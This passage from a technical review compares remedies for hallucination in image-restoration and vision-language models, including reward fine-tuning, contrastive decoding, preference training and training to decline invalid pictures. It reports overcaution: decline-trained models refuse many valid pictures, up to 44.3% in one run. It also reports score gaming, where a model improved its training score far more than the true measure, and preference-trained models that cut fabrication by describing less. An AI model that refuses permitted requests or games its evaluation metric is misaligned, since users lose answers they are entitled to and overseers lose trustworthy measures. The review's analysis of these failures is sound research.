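The quality term used the picture-quality score MUSIQ to discourage blur. The researchers fine-tuned two diffusion models, SeeSR and PASD, for 200 steps each and tested them on 3,000 photographs. GPT-4o rated the outputs out of 5, with higher ratings meaning less hallucination.

| Model | GPT-4o's rating | MUSIQ | PSNR, decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeSR | 2.99 | 68.7 | 23.7 |
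| SeeSR, fine-tuned | 3.85 | 70.3 | 23.0 |
| PASD | 2.54 | 65.5 | 23.6 |
| PASD, fine-tuned | 3.74 | 70.2 | 22.5 |
| SeeSR, last-layer features only | 4.25 | 31.7 | 24.7 |
| SeeSR, pixel accuracy and MUSIQ | 1.61 | 75.0 | 25.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the ratings of both models but lowered their pixel accuracy by about 0.7 to 1.0 decibels. GPT-4o's ratings weren't part of the reward, so they are reasonably independent evidence. The rise in MUSIQ is weaker evidence, because the training rewarded it directly.

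The last two rows show the effects of badly chosen rewards. Rewarding only similarity in the network's last layer reduced hallucination, as measured by GPT-4o, but picture quality collapsed. Rewarding pixel accuracy and MUSIQ raised both scores but made hallucination much worse.

Ryou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called VOSR using VHA+, a fast version of their own hallucination measure, VHA. Lower scores mean less hallucination. On one set of photographs, the VHA+ score fell by 31%, from 0.93 to 0.64, but the VHA score, which VHA+ is supposed to predict, fell by only 7%, from 1.02 to 0.95. On a second set, VHA+ fell by 34% and VHA by 5%.

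Much of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the score used in training. The model may have learned to produce features that score well on VHA+ without removing the false details that the score is meant to represent. Other measures suggest a real but modest improvement, with PSNR rising by 0.4 to 0.5 decibels. Human ratings of the outputs before and after fine-tuning would be a better test than either automatic score.

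### Subtracting what the model expects

Contrastive decoding is a remedy for vision-language models that needs no training. It runs the model twice, once with the real picture and once with an input designed to make it rely more on expectation, such as a very noisy copy. It then combines the two scores for each possible next word:

new score = (1 + α) × score with the picture − α × score with the altered input

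Suppose a desk has a notebook on it, and α is 1. With the clear picture, the model gives "keyboard" a score of 2.0 and "notebook" 1.5. With the noisy picture, the scores are 2.5 and 0.5. The corrected scores are 1.5 for "keyboard" and 2.5 for "notebook", so the answer changes from "keyboard" to "notebook", which is right. A second rule removes any word whose original probability is less than β times that of the most probable word, where β is usually 0.1.

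Contrastive decoding appeared to work on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) showed that much of the improvement came from making the model answer "yes" more often. In one part of the test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39% of the time, although "yes" was the right answer to half the questions. Contrastive decoding raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In another part, where the model already said "yes" too often, the method made it do so even more, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

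The noisy picture was meant to make the model invent objects, but it made the model answer "no" more often. Subtracting the noisy picture's scores therefore pushed the answers towards "yes", whether or not the object was there. Telling the model to answer "yes" whenever possible improved the results about as much.

The rule for removing unlikely words explains another part of the gain. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If it picks at random according to these probabilities, it is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, would have the same effect.

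*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to captions. The table shows the share of captions that named at least one object that was not in the image.

| How the model chose each word | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
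| Contrastive, noisy picture | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive, least informative parts of the picture | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| At random, unlikely words removed | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest fabrication rate for every model. Replacing the contrastive correction with random numbers of a similar size lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2% to 51.4%, so the correction was no better than noise.

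They also looked inside LLaVA as it answered POPE questions. A simple probe could detect from the model's early layers whether an object was present. The altered runs still contained most of this information, so the subtraction cancelled much of it and the correction hardly reflected it. With the noisy picture, the correction pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

Papers on newer variants, including *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) and *Mask What Matters* (2026), still report better POPE scores. Bendre and colleagues tested older methods, so their results don't refute these claims, but they do show that a new method should be compared with greedy decoding and with a random correction before anyone concludes that it reduces hallucination. Layer contrastive decoding also doubles the computation because it runs the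 model twice.

### Training on preferred answers

Preference training uses pairs of descriptions of the same picture, one judged better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares how much the trained model has changed the probability of each description relative to the original model:

margin = log(new probability of better / old probability of better) − log(new probability of worse / old probability of worse)

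The loss falls as the margin grows. If the worse descriptions tend to contain false objects, the model learns to avoid them.

The reported reductions are large. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), standard DPO cut the share of responses with a false object from 53.0% to 37.7%. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) reports a hallucination score of 16.1 on the AMBER benchmark for its own version of DPO, compared with 39.9 for standard DPO. Neither measure counts the real objects a model leaves out. In *Beyond Seeing*, the share of real objects that the models mentioned on AMBER fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4% after training.

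*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested how much of the improvement comes from naming fewer things. It compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with publicly available preference-trained versions of the model. Lee made the original model more likely to end its description early, until it named the same share of real objects as each trained version. The last column shows how much of each trained version's reduction in false mentions this early stopping reproduced on two sets of 500 photographs.

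| Model | Object mentions that were false | Real objects named | Kinds of object per caption | Reduction reproduced by early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 58–61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 61–77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 74–86% |

Most of the reduction in fabrication could therefore come from describing less of the picture. The trained models' captions were still long, and RLAIF-V's were slightly longer than the original model's, so comparing captions of equal length would have missed this. Making the trained models write more brought back only 2 to 9% of the real objects they had stopped mentioning, because the extra text mostly repeated objects they had already named.

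Preference training still removed some false content. When both models mentioned the same share of real objects, RLAIF-V's rate of false mentions was 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower than the original model's. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement, because RLAIF-V had left out few additional real objects there.

Lee also tried to recover the missing objects by adding to the trained model's caption those that only the original model had named, if it had named them with high confidence. On new photographs, this brought the share of real objects named to within one point of the original model's. The share of false objects, counting each object once per caption, was still 1.1 to 5.2 points lower than the original's. So the trade-off isn't completely fixed, though the restored captions contained more false objects than the trained model's own.

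### Learning to decline

Preference training usually assumes that the model has the right picture. Ahmed and colleagues used two stages to train models for cases where it doesn't. The first stage trains the link between the vision encoder and the language model to match a question with its correct picture rather than with others. The second stage shows the model each question with its correct picture and with the three kinds of invalid picture from their tests: blank, unrelated, and wrong but of the right kind. The model learns to answer when given the correct picture and to decline when given any of the other three.

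The researchers applied the method to ten models, some more than once with different random choices in training. In the 15 resulting tests, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four training runs.

| Picture and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, model answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated, model answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
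| Wrong picture of the right kind, model answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct picture, model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remaining mirages are mostly the dangerous kind, in which a model accepts another patient's X-ray. How often a model refuses valid pictures varies a lot between training runs. One run of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 13.5% and refused 6.2% of valid pictures. Another had a mirage rate of 2.9% but refused 44.3%, and its accuracy on valid pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the words that begin a refusal more or less likely.

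To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers varied the training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training on only valid pictures raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank pictures eliminated mirages for blank pictures, but the model still answered 92% of the time when given a wrong picture. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures left the overall rate at 77%. Using all four kinds of examples brought the rate down to 6%, so the model needed examples in which the picture itself was wrong.

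The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. In this model, it worked about as well alone as with the first stage, while the first stage alone increased mirages. The researchers didn't test the second stage alone on all ten models.

A separate filter can reduce mirages without changing the vision-language model. One filter, based on how well the picture matched the question, lowered the mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 6.0%, the same as a trained version in that comparison. But it left fewer correct answers on valid pictures, 38% instead of 45%, because a filter can only discard answers. Instructing the model to decline when the picture doesn't support an answer lowered the rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined to answer on 38% of valid pictures.

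Training a model to decline questions doesn't necessarily make it better at reading valid pictures. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

### Removing false content or marking it

The remedies differ in what would happen to a false detail, such as the second bowel loop or a keyboard that isn't there.

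| Remedy | Effect on a false detail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-chosen measurements | Can rule it out | Scan time or hardware |
| Consistency projection | Removes only what contradicts the measurement | Copies noise and errors in the forward model |
| Several samples, uncertainty maps and masks | Leaves it in place, but may mark it | Calibration images, computation, and areas the user can't rely on |
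| Fine-tuning on a hallucination score | Removes some | Blur, or a better score with little real change |
| Contrastive decoding | Little benefit beyond greedy decoding | Up to twice the computation |
| Preference training | Removes some | Leaves out real objects |
| Training to decline | Replaces the whole answer with a refusal | Refuses some valid pictures |

Filters for image generators also remove false content, by discarding whole pictures, while controlling the score makes the generator produce fewer faulty pictures. The training that flattened false obstacles in depth maps could also flatten real ones. Because so many remedies can remove real content along with false content, a lower fabrication rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much real content the model lost.

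Marking keeps the real content, but the user still has to decide what to do about the doubtful part. Marking is most useful when the user can get more information. A mask over the second bowel loop could prompt a radiologist to check that area in a full-resolution scan, though the mask itself can't show whether the loop exists.
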